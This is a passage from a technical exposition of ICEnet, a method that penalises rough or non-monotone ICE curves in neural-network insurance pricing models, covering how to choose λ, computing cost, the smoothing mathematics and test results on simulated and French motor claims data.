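A penalty changes the network only if smoothing the predictions lowers the penalty by more than it worsens the fit. At λ = 0.001, the rough sequence adds 0.0000145 to the loss. If every policy had that zigzag, training would keep it as long as it lowered the mean deviance by more than 0.0000145. At λ = 10, the zigzag would have to lower the mean deviance by more than 0.145. For comparison, the hybrid networks in the first section improved on a GLM by only about 0.002.

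Richman and Wüthrich therefore advise that λ should usually be large enough to make the penalty comparable in size to the deviance if a constraint is to be enforced strictly. This comparison applies to the penalty on curves the actuary wants to rule out. Once the curves are smooth, the penalty is close to zero even at a high λ, as in the example.

One way to choose λ is to hold back part of the training data as a validation set, train with several values of λ and keep the one with the lowest deviance on the held-back policies. Richman and Wüthrich tried eleven values from 0.00001 to 100,000, using the same value for every penalty in the model. They started each run from the same network, which they had trained to reproduce the average prediction of ten plain networks. Validation deviance was lowest at λ = 1, but only 0.00005 lower than at λ = 0.1. Results on the test data varied more than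 that between training runs of the plain network, with a standard deviation of about 0.00035. Validation could rule out very large values of λ but could hardly distinguish among the small ones.

Validation deviance also measures only fit. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026) met this problem in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, using a related penalty that pulls a network's partial dependence curve towards a chosen formula. They selected λ by validation error alone. In one simulation with 50 training cases, the partial dependence curves were still too high. They attribute this to the selection rule, which ignored the distance from the formula.

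The other way to choose λ is by judgement. The actuary trains the network, inspects the ICE curves of many sample policies, and adjusts λ until the curves look acceptable. Actuaries often set the weight in Whittaker–Henderson smoothing the same way. This method suits commercial and regulatory requirements, which are hard to express as a number, but the chosen λ depends on who inspects the curves and which policies they sample.

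Richman and Wüthrich chose the weights for their main French model by judgement, without considering predictive performance, and used smoothness weights of 10 for driver age and 1 for the other four covariates. In their experience, combining judgement with predictive performance works well, and they mention automated searches over λ as another possibility. The weight can also change during training. *DIM* (2025) multiplies squared monotonicity violations by an adaptive weight and adds them to a network's mean squared error.

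A weight λ chosen on one grid does not suit another, because refining the grid while keeping λ the same weakens the smoothing. Halving the distance between grid values divides the third differences of a smoothly curving effect by about 8 and their squares by about 64. The penalty then sums twice as many terms, so its value for the same curve falls to about 1/32 of what it was.

### Computing cost and the Local ICEnet

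Each additional grid value requires one more prediction per policy, and each additional covariate requires another grid, so the number of calculations grows linearly with both. Training time grows more slowly in practice because a graphics processor (GPU) makes many of the predictions at once.

In a simulation with eight covariates and 100 grid values for each, Richman and Wüthrich's ICEnet needed 801 predictions per row. It took about 6 minutes to train, versus 1.5 for the plain network. Doubling the number of grid values raised the training time by only half, to about 9 minutes. On the French data, the plain network took about 3 minutes and the ICEnet about 12. These comparisons understate the extra work, since the plain networks ran on a CPU and the ICEnets on a GPU.

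The number of predictions would grow much faster if the grid had to cover every combination of covariate values. For the five French covariates, such a grid would have 111 × 100 × 83 × 77 × 12 points, or about 851 million, and a sixth covariate with 100 values would multiply that by 100. In the ICEnet, the sixth covariate would add only 100 predictions per policy. Grid size matters because penalties work less well on sparse grids. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) reports that networks trained with a penalty satisfied their constraints less well as the number of dimensions rose and the training grid became sparser. The ICEnet avoids a joint grid by taking each real policy and varying one covariate at a time.

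Richman and Wüthrich also propose the Local ICEnet, which reduces computation by calculating each ICE curve only in a short window around the policy's observed value. The window covers the observed grid value and two values on each side, so a 43-year-old driver's curve might run from age 41 to 45. For the youngest and oldest drivers, the window is the first or last five values of the grid. Five values make the smallest symmetric window that contains a third difference, and it contains two, as in the worked example above.

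With five covariates, the Local ICEnet needs 25 pseudo-data predictions per policy instead of 383. Training took about 12 minutes without a GPU, roughly as long as the full ICEnet took with one.

The shorter curves need larger weights, since a window has only two third differences and a full driver-age curve has 80. Richman and Wüthrich raised the smoothness weight for driver age from 10 to 200, the other smoothness weights from 1 to 10, and the monotonicity weights from 100 to 200.

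Together, the policies' windows cover every age at which the insurer has customers, but the penalty applies to only part of each policy's curve. For example, the loss does not directly constrain the network's prediction for a 20-year-old's row with the age changed to 60. This hardly matters for the next renewal, when the driver will be 21, but it matters more if the actuary later judges the model by full ICE curves, which include ages outside each policy's window.

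### Penalising the average curve

Richman and Wüthrich mention another variant, in which the penalties apply to the partial dependence curve of each batch:

$$\lambda^{s} \sum_{u=4}^{K} \left(\Delta^3\, \text{PD}_u\right)^2.$$

Penalizing the average curve takes just as many predictions, because the average still needs every ICE curve in the batch. It is also a weaker requirement. Smoothing every ICE curve smooths the average, as Richman and Wüthrich point out, but smoothing the average can leave individual customers with erratic prices. This happens with the two drivers from the previous section whose prices zigzag in opposite directions. From age 41 to 44, driver A's prices have a third difference of €40 and driver B's have one of −€40, so the ICE penalty is 1,600 for each driver before weighting. Their average price rises by €2 a year, so its third difference is zero, and so is the penalty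 on the average curve.

An average curve is more useful when the analyst has outside knowledge of its shape. Claes and colleagues replace the roughness measure with the squared distance between the network's partial dependence curve and a formula. For the strength of concrete as it ages, for instance, they used

$$h(\text{age}) = \phi_0 \ln(\text{age}) + \phi_1.$$

The analyst chooses the logarithmic shape and estimates the constants $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ from the data. Claes and colleagues first fit the formula to the raw outcomes. They then train the network on $(1-\lambda)$ times its prediction error plus λ times its distance from the formula, stopping every 50 passes through the data to update the constants from the network's current curve. Since the logarithm is smooth, the penalty also smooths the average effect, but it is much stricter than a smoothness penalty because it pulls the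 effect toward a logarithmic curve.

In a test on 1,030 concrete samples with eight covariates, networks were trained on only 100, 50 or 25 of the samples. The penalty reduced prediction error on the remaining samples, especially when the training set was small. With 100 training samples, the network without the penalty predicted about as well.

The choice of grid mattered when the networks had to predict outside their training range. In one experiment, the networks were trained only on concrete up to 15 days old and tested on older samples. A penalty at evenly spaced ages across the whole range gave errors close to those of networks trained on all ages. A penalty only at the ages in the training data helped little, and made the predictions worse when the training set was small, because no penalty kept the curve close to the logarithm after day 15. The French ICEnet has the same limit. Its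 grids consist of values and percentiles from the data, so its smoothness penalty affects predictions beyond the highest observed value only through the shared weights.

Claes and colleagues leave ICE curves to future work, noting that they could help where opposite effects cancel in the average. Richman and Wüthrich had already used ICE curves in the loss, but to enforce smoothness and monotonicity rather than to match a formula.

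### Penalties on derivatives

A penalty can also use the slope of the prediction at a point instead of the difference between neighbouring grid values. Training software already computes how the loss changes with each weight by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule through the network's layers. The same procedure gives the slope of the prediction with respect to any numerical covariate, without a grid or pseudo-data.

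Gupta, Shukla and colleagues (2019), in *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?*, built a monotonicity penalty this way. For covariates in a set $M$ that should all raise the prediction, it is

$$\sum_i \max\left(0,\; -\sum_{j \in M} \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial x_j}\right).$$

Slopes can cancel in the inner sum. If a case has a slope of +3 in one covariate and −2 in another, the sum is +1 and the penalty is zero, although the second effect runs in the forbidden direction. *WTNN* (Rives, Lopez and Bousquet, 2025) adapts the penalty by giving each slope its own term, so the −2 would add 2 to the penalty. Its data come from three fleets of military vehicles, with 37 covariates. The network predicts the two parameters of a Weibull distribution, a standard model for lifetimes, used here for how long a vehicle runs before its next period out of service.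 The penalty can encode the expectation that a vehicle with more kilometres or engine hours fails sooner, all else being equal.

To test the penalty, Gupta and colleagues in effect computed an ICE curve for each case and counted the cases whose curve never moved in the wrong direction. In a network that predicted income from census data, 85.6 percent of cases passed for education level. In a test on the price of an airline extra, 98.5 percent passed. Some cases may have failed the education test because the penalty applies to the slope only at each person's actual education level, so the curve can still fall elsewhere. The penalty's weight may also have been too low. Gupta and colleagues used one weight for all monotone covariates, so the penalty could fall for one without falling equally for another, and they call the weighting of the loss terms an open problem.

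Penalties on derivatives have another problem in ReLU networks. Unless the output is exponential, the prediction is piecewise linear in each covariate, so its second and third derivatives are zero everywhere except at the corners, where they don't exist. The three-unit zigzag from the first section takes the values 0, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.04 at ages 41 to 44. A penalty on its third derivative would be zero between the corners, but its third difference on the grid is 0.10. An exponential output makes the higher derivatives nonzero, but they still don't capture the corners that cause the zigzag. Differences are therefore the safer choice for a network like the ICEnet's.

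*Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Solving Derivative-Constrained PDEs* (2026) states that if a loss contains derivatives up to order $k$, the activation function should in practice have $k+1$ continuous derivatives. The hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function, satisfies this for every $k$. First-derivative penalties are less demanding, because a ReLU network has a well-defined slope everywhere except at its corners. A monotonicity penalty would penalize the zigzag's slope of −0.02 between ages 42 and 43.

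Another option is to penalise curvature inside the network. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) has a trainable curve on each connection where an ordinary network has a single weight. *KANs need curvature* (2026) penalises the squared second derivative of each curve, integrated over its range. On a test function of two covariates, this cut total curvature to a third or less at the same or nearly the same accuracy. The penalty applies to each curve separately, but the prediction combines many of them, so an actuary would still have to check the ICE curves.

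Recent insurance work uses these kinds of penalties mainly to approximate known calculations. Seow (2026), in *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, describes a monotonicity penalty for the price of catastrophe bonds, whose investors can lose their money after a disaster. The penalty constrains how the price changes with the rate of catastrophes, the interest rate and the loss that triggers the bond.

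*Insurance Reserve Intelligence Platform* (2026) trains a network on synthetic policies to predict life insurance reserves, the money an insurer sets aside for future claims. Its loss combines the prediction error with penalties that encourage smoothness, monotonicity, solvency and agreement with Thiele's equation, which describes how a reserve changes over time. The network explained 98.9 percent of the variance in reserves and ran about 120 times faster than the standard calculation, but monotonicity remained one of its main limitations despite the penalty.

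## What the mathematics says the penalty can and cannot force

The ICEnet's smoothness penalty comes from Whittaker–Henderson smoothing, which is simple enough to solve exactly. Whittaker proposed the method for mortality tables in 1922, and Henderson improved it in 1924. Actuaries in many countries still use it (Biessy, 2023, *Revisiting Whittaker-Henderson Smoothing*). Its exact solution helps separate the effects of the penalty from those of the network.

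### The exact solution for a single curve

The actuary starts with an observed rate $y_i$ at each of $n$ evenly spaced ages and looks for smoothed rates $\theta_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(y_i - \theta_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} \left(\Delta^q \theta_i\right)^2.$$

The weights $w_i$ are larger at ages with more data, and $q$ is the order of the differences, which is 3 in the ICEnet. Let $W$ be the diagonal matrix of weights and $D$ the matrix that turns a list of rates into its differences. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives $(W + \lambda D^\top D)\,\theta = Wy$, so the solution is

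$$\hat\theta = (W + \lambda D^\top D)^{-1}\, W y.$$

This makes the method a special case of ridge regression, as *Resolving features and derivatives in noisy data using weighted Whittaker-Henderson smoothing* (2025) points out.

The zigzag prices from the first section have a single third difference, €40. With equal weights of 1, the formula subtracts $40\lambda/(1+20\lambda)$ times the pattern (−1, 3, −3, 1) from them:

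| λ | Age 41 | Age 42 | Age 43 | Age 44 | Third difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | €400 | €412 | €404 | €416 | €40 |
| 0.05 | €401 | €409 | €407 | €415 | €20 |
| 1 | €401.90 | €406.29 | €409.71 | €414.10 | €1.90 |
| Limit as λ grows | €402 | €406 | €410 | €414 | €0 |

Biessy notes that the smoothed rates are biased, because their expected value is $(W + \lambda D^\top D)^{-1}W$ times the true rates. But if the weights are the inverse variances of the observations, one can treat the penalty as a prior belief and calculate an interval around each smoothed rate to show its uncertainty.

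Penalised splines, which Eilers and Marx introduced in 1996, work much like Whittaker–Henderson smoothing, but they build the curve from a small number of smooth pieces instead of using a free value at every age. The curve is still a linear function of its coefficients, so an exact solution still exists.

A network loses this, because its predictions are not linear in its weights. Training has to approach a minimum in small steps, and the result depends on the starting weights. The weights are also shared between covariates. Take the first section's unit that mixes age with the bonus-malus score, $\max(0, \text{age} + 0.1 \times \text{score} - 52)$, with a coefficient of −0.05. For a 60-year-old, it lowers the log frequency by 0.005 for each extra point of score. If training halves the coefficient to soften the bend in age, it also halves the score's effect through this unit. Other units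 may compensate, but smoothing the effect of one covariate can change the effects of the others, which doesn't happen when an actuary smooths a single mortality table.

### What remains under a very heavy penalty

A third-difference penalty is zero only if every third difference is zero. The second differences are then all equal, so the first differences change by a constant amount, and the curve must have the form

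$$f_u = a + bu + cu^2,$$

where $u$ is the position on the grid. As λ grows, Whittaker–Henderson smoothing therefore approaches the quadratic that best fits the data. In the table, that quadratic happens to be a straight line.

The smoothness penalty can be zero for a curve that changes direction. For example, the frequency $0.06 + 0.00004\,(\text{age} - 50)^2$ falls from 0.101 at age 18 to 0.06 at age 50, then rises to 0.096 at age 80, and its smoothness penalty on a grid of whole years is zero at any λ. Richman and Wüthrich expect that an extremely large smoothness or monotonicity weight will make the predictions constant or strictly monotone in that covariate. This doesn't follow from the penalties alone, since the smoothness penalty allows the U-shape and the monotonicity penalty allows flat stretches.

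It is a more reasonable expectation for their particular network. With the other covariates fixed, a ReLU network's log frequency is a line with corners. Between two corners, the frequency changes by the same factor $r$ at each step of an evenly spaced grid, so $f_u = Ar^u$ and

$$\Delta^3 f_u = A\,r^{u-3}(r-1)^3,$$

which is zero only if $r = 1$. To follow the U-shape exactly, the network needs a corner within every run of four grid values, or at least 20 corners over the 83 driver ages. It would have to place them correctly for every policy.

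A gently sloping exponential without corners is much easier to produce, and its penalty is tiny. If the frequency starts at 0.1 and rises by 1 percent a year, the penalty over 83 ages is about 0.0000002 at λ = 100,000. A single corner at a grid value, where the growth rate changes by 1 percentage point, adds about 0.2 to the penalty at the same λ, nearly as much as the mean deviance on the French data. A heavy penalty therefore pushes this network towards curves with few corners. An exponential with no corners is monotone, and only a far larger λ would penalize its slope enough to force it flat. In the French experiment, which the next section covers, λ = 100,000 flattened some average curves but not others.

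A different activation function would change the limit. *Differentiable Neural Networks with RePU Activation* (Shen, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) studies units that raise the ReLU to a power $p$ of 2 or more. It proves that networks of these units can represent every polynomial exactly, while ReLU networks can only approximate polynomials. For example, two units with $p = 2$ give an exact square, since $x^2 = \max(0,x)^2 + \max(0,-x)^2$. Without an exponential output, a network of these units could therefore keep the U-shape under any smoothness penalty.

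The effect of the penalty also depends on the order of the derivative it penalises. *Semi-Supervised Deep Sobolev Regression* (Ding, Duan and colleagues, 2024) penalises the squared slope of the prediction. Any nonzero slope adds to this penalty, so the best prediction approaches a constant as λ grows.

### Effects of the grid and the scale

The ICEnet's differences are not adjusted for the distance between grid values, so a percentile grid makes smoothness relative to rank. Suppose four neighbouring percentiles of population density are 10, 20, 40 and 80 inhabitants per square kilometre. If frequency is a straight line in density, rising by 0.0001 for each additional inhabitant per square kilometre, its third difference is 0.001. The third difference is zero if frequency instead rises by 0.001 at each grid step, which makes it linear in the logarithm of density.

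The statistical case for using rank is that each percentile step covers about 1 percent of the policies, so the penalty allows less curvature per unit of density where policies are sparse and the data are noisier. But two insurers with different portfolios would give the same density curve different penalties.

An actuary who wants smoothness in density itself can divide each difference by the distance it covers, starting with

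$$\frac{f_u - f_{u-1}}{a_u - a_{u-1}}.$$

In the example, the straight line in density then has a constant slope of 0.0001, so its higher differences are zero. *Bayesian Trend Filtering* (2015) uses this kind of difference matrix, which depends on the actual input values.

The scale of the predictions matters as well. Multiplying a curve by $c$ multiplies its penalty by $c^2$, which is why the high-risk driver in the last section had nine times the penalty for the same percentage zigzag. The deviance grows more slowly. If the true expected number of claims is $\mu$ and the prediction is too high by a small proportion $\varepsilon$, the expected deviance rises by

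$$2\mu\left[\varepsilon - \log(1+\varepsilon)\right] \approx \mu\,\varepsilon^2.$$

When one driver has three times the risk of another, the same percentage error adds only three times as much to the deviance. The penalty on the high-risk driver's curve is therefore three times as strong relative to the data.

Penalising the log frequency would remove this effect, because $\log(cf) = \log c + \log f$ and differencing removes the constant $\log c$. It would also change which curves go unpenalised. On an evenly spaced grid, these would include every exponential, however steep, and a very large λ would push the fitted curve towards the exponential of a quadratic.

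### Gaps between grid values

The penalty doesn't directly constrain the curve between grid values. This doesn't matter for driver age if the insurer records age in whole years and the grid includes all of them. But many policies have a density between two of the grid's percentiles, and the curve could jump or dip there without penalty.

*Monotone Cubic B-Splines with a Neural-Network Generator* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for cubic splines, which are cubic curves joined at points called knots. A rising spline must have a non-negative slope at every knot, but this isn't enough to make it rise everywhere. For example, a cubic with slope $(2x-1)^2 - 0.2$ between knots at 0 and 1 has a slope of 0.8 at both knots, yet it falls between about 0.28 and 0.72. The paper guarantees that the spline rises everywhere by requiring its coefficients to increase, a stricter condition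 that also rules out some rising splines.

Trained networks can violate a constraint between the points where the penalty checks it. In one test in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, a network with sine activations was trained to fit a rising curve, with a monotonicity penalty at 200 fixed points. The penalty reached zero during training, but the learned curve still fell in places between those points.

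### Average roughness and individual roughness

The third difference of an average is the average of the third differences. Write $r_{i,u}$ for policy $i$'s third difference at grid value $u$, and $\bar r_u$ for the average over all $N$ policies, which is the third difference of the partial dependence curve. Since the variance of the $r_{i,u}$ at each grid value is their mean square minus the square of their mean,

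$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_u r_{i,u}^2 = \sum_u \bar r_u^{\,2} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_u \left(r_{i,u} - \bar r_u\right)^2.$$

The last term can't be negative, so the squared roughness of the partial dependence curve is at most the average squared roughness of the ICE curves. The two are equal only if all policies have the same third differences.

The converse is false. In the example of the two drivers with opposite zigzags, all of the roughness is in the last term, so none of it appears in the average curve.

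Similarly, the average curve's monotonicity penalty is never larger than the average penalty of the ICE curves. Where one driver's curve rises and another's falls, the steps can cancel when the curves are averaged, but not when each curve is penalized separately. The average curve can therefore be monotone even when many of the ICE curves aren't.

Even the ICE penalty gives limited protection to individual customers, because training averages it over policies. The rough sequence in the last section had a weighted penalty of 0.145. If only one policy in a thousand had that curve and the rest were smooth, the penalty would add 0.000145 to the mean loss, which is less than half the variation in test deviance between training runs of the plain network.

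### Why a finite penalty guarantees nothing

Richman and Wüthrich warn that the ICEnet guarantees neither smoothness nor monotonicity unless the penalty weights are appropriate. The exact solution for the zigzag prices shows why. The remaining third difference is $40/(1+20\lambda)$, which shrinks as λ grows but is never zero at a finite λ. As the roughness shrinks, removing more of it lowers the penalty by less, until the reduction no longer outweighs the loss of fit.

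For monotonicity, the outcome depends on whether the penalty squares the violations. Suppose the data show a frequency of 0.10 at one bonus-malus score and 0.08 at the next, but the frequency should rise. Let $g$ be the size of the fall that remains after training. With squared error and equal weights, the best fit moves both values towards each other by the same amount. The loss is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.02 - g)^2 + \lambda g \qquad\text{or}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(0.02 - g)^2 + \lambda g^2.$$

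The first loss, which uses the size of the violation, has its minimum at $g = 0.02 - \lambda$ until λ reaches 0.02, and at zero for any larger λ. The second loss has its minimum at $g = 0.02/(1+2\lambda)$. The remaining fall is 0.0067 at λ = 1 and about 0.0001 at λ = 100, but it never reaches zero. This is why the squared steps in the ICEnet's published code tend to leave small violations.

An unsquared penalty does not reliably remove violations from a network either. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* describes a test with 100 noisy observations of a curve that dips slightly in the middle. Networks had to fit these data with a rising curve, and as long as violations persisted, training raised λ up to a cap. Without a penalty, the slope was negative at about 24 percent of the 10,000 points checked. The penalty reduced this to 0.6 percent, but only 2 of the 100 training runs had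 no violations.

The paper attributes the remaining violations to drift. Once the slope at a point is safely positive, the penalty has no gradient there, so later steps that improve the fit can push the slope below zero again. In a separate task with no data to fit, the penalty removed all violations and the network then stopped changing, which supports this explanation.

The paper's own method trains a second network whose outputs can't be negative, and penalises the distance between those outputs and the first network's slopes. This penalty usually leaves some gradient even where the slopes are positive. None of the 100 runs had violations at the checked points, but the mean absolute error on the training data was slightly higher, at 0.096 compared with 0.092 for the ordinary penalty.

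The ICEnet's smoothness penalty doesn't drift in this way, because it has a gradient wherever a third difference is not zero. Its weakness is that the gradient shrinks as the roughness does.

### Squared and absolute differences

Squaring also determines which kind of roughness remains. Four third differences of 0.01 have the same absolute total as one of 0.04, but their squares sum to 0.0004 rather than 0.0016. A squared penalty therefore tends to leave many small changes rather than one sharp kink. An absolute penalty is the same for both, and it can set many differences exactly to zero for the same reason that the unsquared monotonicity penalty could remove the fall completely.

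Trend filtering is a smoothing method that uses the absolute version of the penalty. It penalizes the sum of the absolute changes in a discrete derivative from one data point to the next, as *Divided Differences, Falling Factorials, and Discrete Splines* (2020) explains. The fitted curve consists of polynomial pieces that join at some of the data points. *Adaptive piecewise polynomial estimation via trend filtering* (2013) compared trend filtering with squared-penalty splines in simulations, with both methods optimally tuned. The two gave similar estimates when the true curve was equally smooth throughout, but trend filtering did better when the curve was smooth in some places and wiggly in others.

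This matters for insurance if the frequency really does jump, as it might at the entry level, a bonus-malus score of 100. On an otherwise flat curve, a jump of size $J$ produces third differences of $J$, $-2J$ and $J$, so the squared penalty is $6J^2$ and the absolute penalty is $4J$. Making the jump ten times as large multiplies the squared penalty by 100 but the absolute penalty by only ten. A squared penalty strong enough to remove small wiggles is therefore likely to turn a large real jump into a slope. Leaving the entry level out of the smoothness penalty would avoid this.

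### What convergence theory adds

A model can fit well and still be rough. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\sin(kx)/k$, which approaches zero as $k$ grows while its slope still swings between −1 and 1. Its higher derivatives grow with $k$. At $k = 100$, the function is never more than 0.01 from zero, but its third derivative reaches 10,000. More data may therefore improve a plain network's predictions without making its curves smooth.

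Shen and colleagues prove how fast a network with a monotonicity penalty on its slopes approaches the truth. They assume that the true function rises in all $d$ covariates and has $s$ continuous derivatives. With $n$ cases, a suitably sized network and $\lambda = n^{-(s+1)/(d+2s)}$, the expected squared error is at most

$$C\,(\log n)^5\, n^{-2s/(d+2s)},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $n$. Apart from the logarithm, this is the best rate that any method can guarantee for such functions. The bound on the remaining violations of monotonicity shrinks more slowly, at the rate $n^{-(s-1)/(d+2s)}$.

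With five covariates and two derivatives, and ignoring the logarithms, ten times as much data would have these effects:

| Quantity | Rate | Divided by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bound on squared error | $n^{-4/9}$ | 2.8 |
| Bound on monotonicity violations | $n^{-1/9}$ | 1.3 |
| Penalty weight λ | $n^{-1/3}$ | 2.2 |

Halving the bound on violations would take 512 times as much data. A larger λ strengthens the guarantee of monotonicity but makes the predictions converge more slowly.

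If the true function is not monotone, the error bound has an extra term, equal to λ times the average violation in the true function. More data does not shrink this term, so λ must go to zero as the data grow. The best rate Shen and colleagues prove in this case is $n^{-2s/(d+4s)}$. In the example, ten times as much data would halve the bound instead of dividing it by 2.8.

Ding and colleagues find a similar trade-off for their penalty on squared slopes. Their error bound is the sum of a term proportional to λ and a term that shrinks at the best possible rate. If λ shrinks at that rate, the predictions converge as fast as possible and the average squared slope stays bounded. To prove that the slopes also approach the true slopes, they need λ to shrink more slowly, which also slows the guaranteed rate for the predictions.

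These theorems don't apply directly to the French ICEnet. They concern squared error and first derivatives, while the ICEnet uses the Poisson deviance and third differences. They also assume that the activation functions are smoother than the ReLU and that training finds the best network of a given size. Ding and colleagues allow the penalty to use extra cases without outcomes, much like pseudo-data. But their theory requires that real data could occur wherever those cases fall, and the ICEnet's pseudo-data can include combinations of covariates that no real policy could have.

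## What experiments on simulated and real insurance data found

Richman and Wüthrich tested the ICEnet on simulated data and on the French motor data, and published both sets of results in 2024. The covariates' true effects are known only for the simulated data, but the French data allowed them to measure how well each network predicts real claims.

### A simulation with a known answer

The simulation has eight covariates, drawn from a normal distribution. They are uncorrelated except for $x_2$ and $x_8$, which have a correlation of 0.5. The mean response is

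$$\mu = \frac{x_1}{2} - \frac{x_2^2}{4} + \frac{|x_3|\sin(2x_3)}{2} + \frac{x_4x_5}{2} + \frac{x_5^2x_6}{8},$$

so $x_7$ and $x_8$ have no effect of their own. The effect of $x_1$ is a straight line. The effect of $x_3$ falls, rises between about −1 and 1, and then falls again. The slope in $x_4$ is $x_5/2$, which means that its true ICE curves rise for some cases and fall for others.

Richman and Wüthrich added normal noise with a variance of 1. Even the true formula would therefore have a mean squared error of about 1 on the test data, so only the excess over 1 reflects a model's errors. They trained a plain network and an ICEnet once each. The ICEnet had a smoothness weight of 0.001 for every covariate and a monotonicity weight of 0.1 for $x_1$, whose true effect rises. They then trained another ICEnet with a monotonicity weight of 100 on $x_3$, whose true effect is not monotone.

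| Network | Training error | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | 1.0201 | 1.0287 |
| ICEnet | 1.0082 | 1.0278 |
| ICEnet with $x_3$ forced to be monotone | 1.1274 | 1.1341 |

The test errors of the plain network and the first ICEnet differ by 0.0009, which is too little to credit to the penalties. With 10,000 test cases and predictions that typically differ by 0.1, noise in the responses would move the difference in error by about 0.002 either way. The training errors also suggest that chance played a part. The plain network has the higher training error, but it would have the lower one if both networks had reached the minimum of their loss, because its loss is squared error alone and the ICEnet's also includes the penalties. Training kept the weights from the pass through the data with the lowest validation error, and the two networks probably stopped at different distances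 from their minimum.

The wrong constraint on $x_3$ raised the test error by 0.106, far more than chance could explain. This is close to the smallest increase such a constraint could cause. If the covariates have variance 1, the $x_3$ term accounts for about 0.126 of the variance of the response. The best rising curve can capture only about 0.02 of that, which leaves an error of about 0.10. A large penalty weight therefore enforces an actuary's mistaken belief as effectively as a correct one. Here the test error clearly revealed the mistake because the true effect of $x_3$ was strong and common to all cases.

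The ICEnet's partial dependence curves were much less jagged than the plain network's at the extreme values of each covariate, and some were closer to the true curves. Its ICE curves also changed as intended. Richman and Wüthrich picked three test cases for which the plain network's curves in $x_1$ were the least monotone. The ICEnet's curves for these cases rose throughout.

Although $x_7$ is irrelevant, both networks gave it a partial dependence curve that isn't flat. The smoothness penalty doesn't help, because a gentle slope adds almost nothing to it. The ICEnet can therefore produce a spurious effect that looks smooth and plausible, and Richman and Wüthrich advise selecting the variables before applying the ICEnet.

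Because the formula behind the simulated data is known, one could measure how far each ICE curve is from its true curve over many simulated data sets. The published comparison instead uses single training runs and plots of the curves. It is good evidence that the penalties make the curves smoother and more monotone, but only weak evidence that they bring the curves closer to the true ones.

### Accuracy on the French motor data

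The French training set contains the 610,206 policies from the first section. The test set contains another 67,801 policies, with 2,644 claims in 35,967 years of exposure. This is a frequency of 0.0735 claims per year, almost the same as in the training set.

Because training is partly random, Richman and Wüthrich trained each version of the network ten times. They report the average and standard deviation of the test deviance across the ten runs. They also report the deviance of an ensemble that averages the ten networks' predictions for each policy.

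| Network | Average test deviance | Standard deviation | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | 0.2387 | 0.00035 | 0.2383 |
| ICEnet, both penalties | 0.2388 | 0.00024 | 0.2385 |
| ICEnet, smoothness only | 0.2388 | 0.00039 | 0.2385 |
| ICEnet, monotonicity only | 0.2385 | 0.00014 | 0.2382 |

They conclude that the two penalties together make the network only marginally worse, that smoothing is the main cause of the decline, and that the monotonicity penalty improves on the plain network. They reached the same conclusions using mean squared error and mean absolute error.

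The standard deviations allow a check on these claims. An average of ten runs varies less than a single run, by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$. For the plain network and the ICEnet with both penalties, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.00035^2 + 0.00024^2}{10}} \approx 0.00013.$$

The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| Comparison | Change in deviance | Standard error |
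| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding both penalties to the plain network | +0.0001 | 0.00013 |
| Adding only the smoothness penalty | +0.0001 | 0.00017 |
| Adding only the monotonicity penalty | −0.0002 | 0.00012 |
| Adding smoothness to a network with the monotonicity penalty | +0.0003 | 0.00009 |

The ICEnet's overall increase in deviance is smaller than its standard error, so these runs don't establish that it predicts worse than the plain network. The improvement from the monotonicity penalty is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce. The clearest result is in the last row, where the smoothness penalty raised the deviance by more than three standard errors. Rounding adds some uncertainty to all four differences, since a reported change of 0.0003 could be anything from 0.0002 to 0.0004.

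These standard errors cover only the randomness of training. Every network was tested on the same 67,801 policies, and in a different year, different drivers would have made claims. If two models' predictions typically differ by 10 percent, the randomness in which policies have claims gives the difference in test deviance a standard deviation of about 0.00015. Even the change of 0.0003 is then only about two standard deviations.

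The differences between training and test deviance are consistent with the penalties reducing overfitting. The plain network's average deviance was 0.0006 higher on the test data than on the training data (0.2387 against 0.2381). The difference was 0.0002 for the ICEnet with both penalties and 0.0001 for the ICEnet with only the monotonicity penalty.

A monotonicity penalty should help when the true effect is monotone and the network is flexible enough to fit noise. On simulated data with monotone effects, *DIM* found that its penalty lowered the test error by up to 19.6 percent in one of the networks but hardly changed the error of simpler networks. The French result is in the same direction but much weaker.

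### How large the differences are

A deviance of 0.2387 means little without something to compare it with. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025) lists the scores of older models on the same split of the French data:

| Model | Test deviance |
| --- | --- |
| Same frequency for every policy | 0.25445 |
| GLM with 50 parameters | 0.24102 |
| Additive model with spline curves | 0.23956 |
| Plain network with 792 parameters | 0.23819 |

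The GLM achieves about 85 percent of the improvement that Richman and Wüthrich's plain network makes over predicting the same frequency for everyone. The network's advantage over the GLM is about 0.0023. The change of 0.0001 from adding both penalties is about 4 percent of that advantage, and the change of 0.0003 is about 13 percent.

The financial effect is harder to judge. According to *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*, reducing deviance by around 1 percent may be financially substantial across a large portfolio. One percent of the French deviance is 0.0024, which is eight times the largest change in the ICEnet comparisons.

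The 792-parameter network in the table is also plain, with layers of 20, 15 and 10 units. Its average deviance is about 0.0005 lower than that of the larger plain network in the ICEnet study. Choices of network size and training therefore affected accuracy more than either penalty did. Comparisons between papers are approximate, though, because even their claim counts differ slightly. *The Credibility Transformer* (2024) reports 2,645 test claims, while Richman and Wüthrich report 2,644. One extra claim on a policy with 0.05 expected claims would raise the mean deviance by 0.00006.

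### Raising the penalty weight

When Richman and Wüthrich tried different values of λ, starting each time from a network that imitated the plain ensemble, they obtained these deviances:

| λ | Validation deviance | Test deviance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting network, no penalty | 0.23232 | 0.23829 |
| 0.00001 | 0.23276 | 0.23856 |
| 0.001 | 0.23243 | 0.23837 |
| 0.1 | 0.23241 | 0.23856 |
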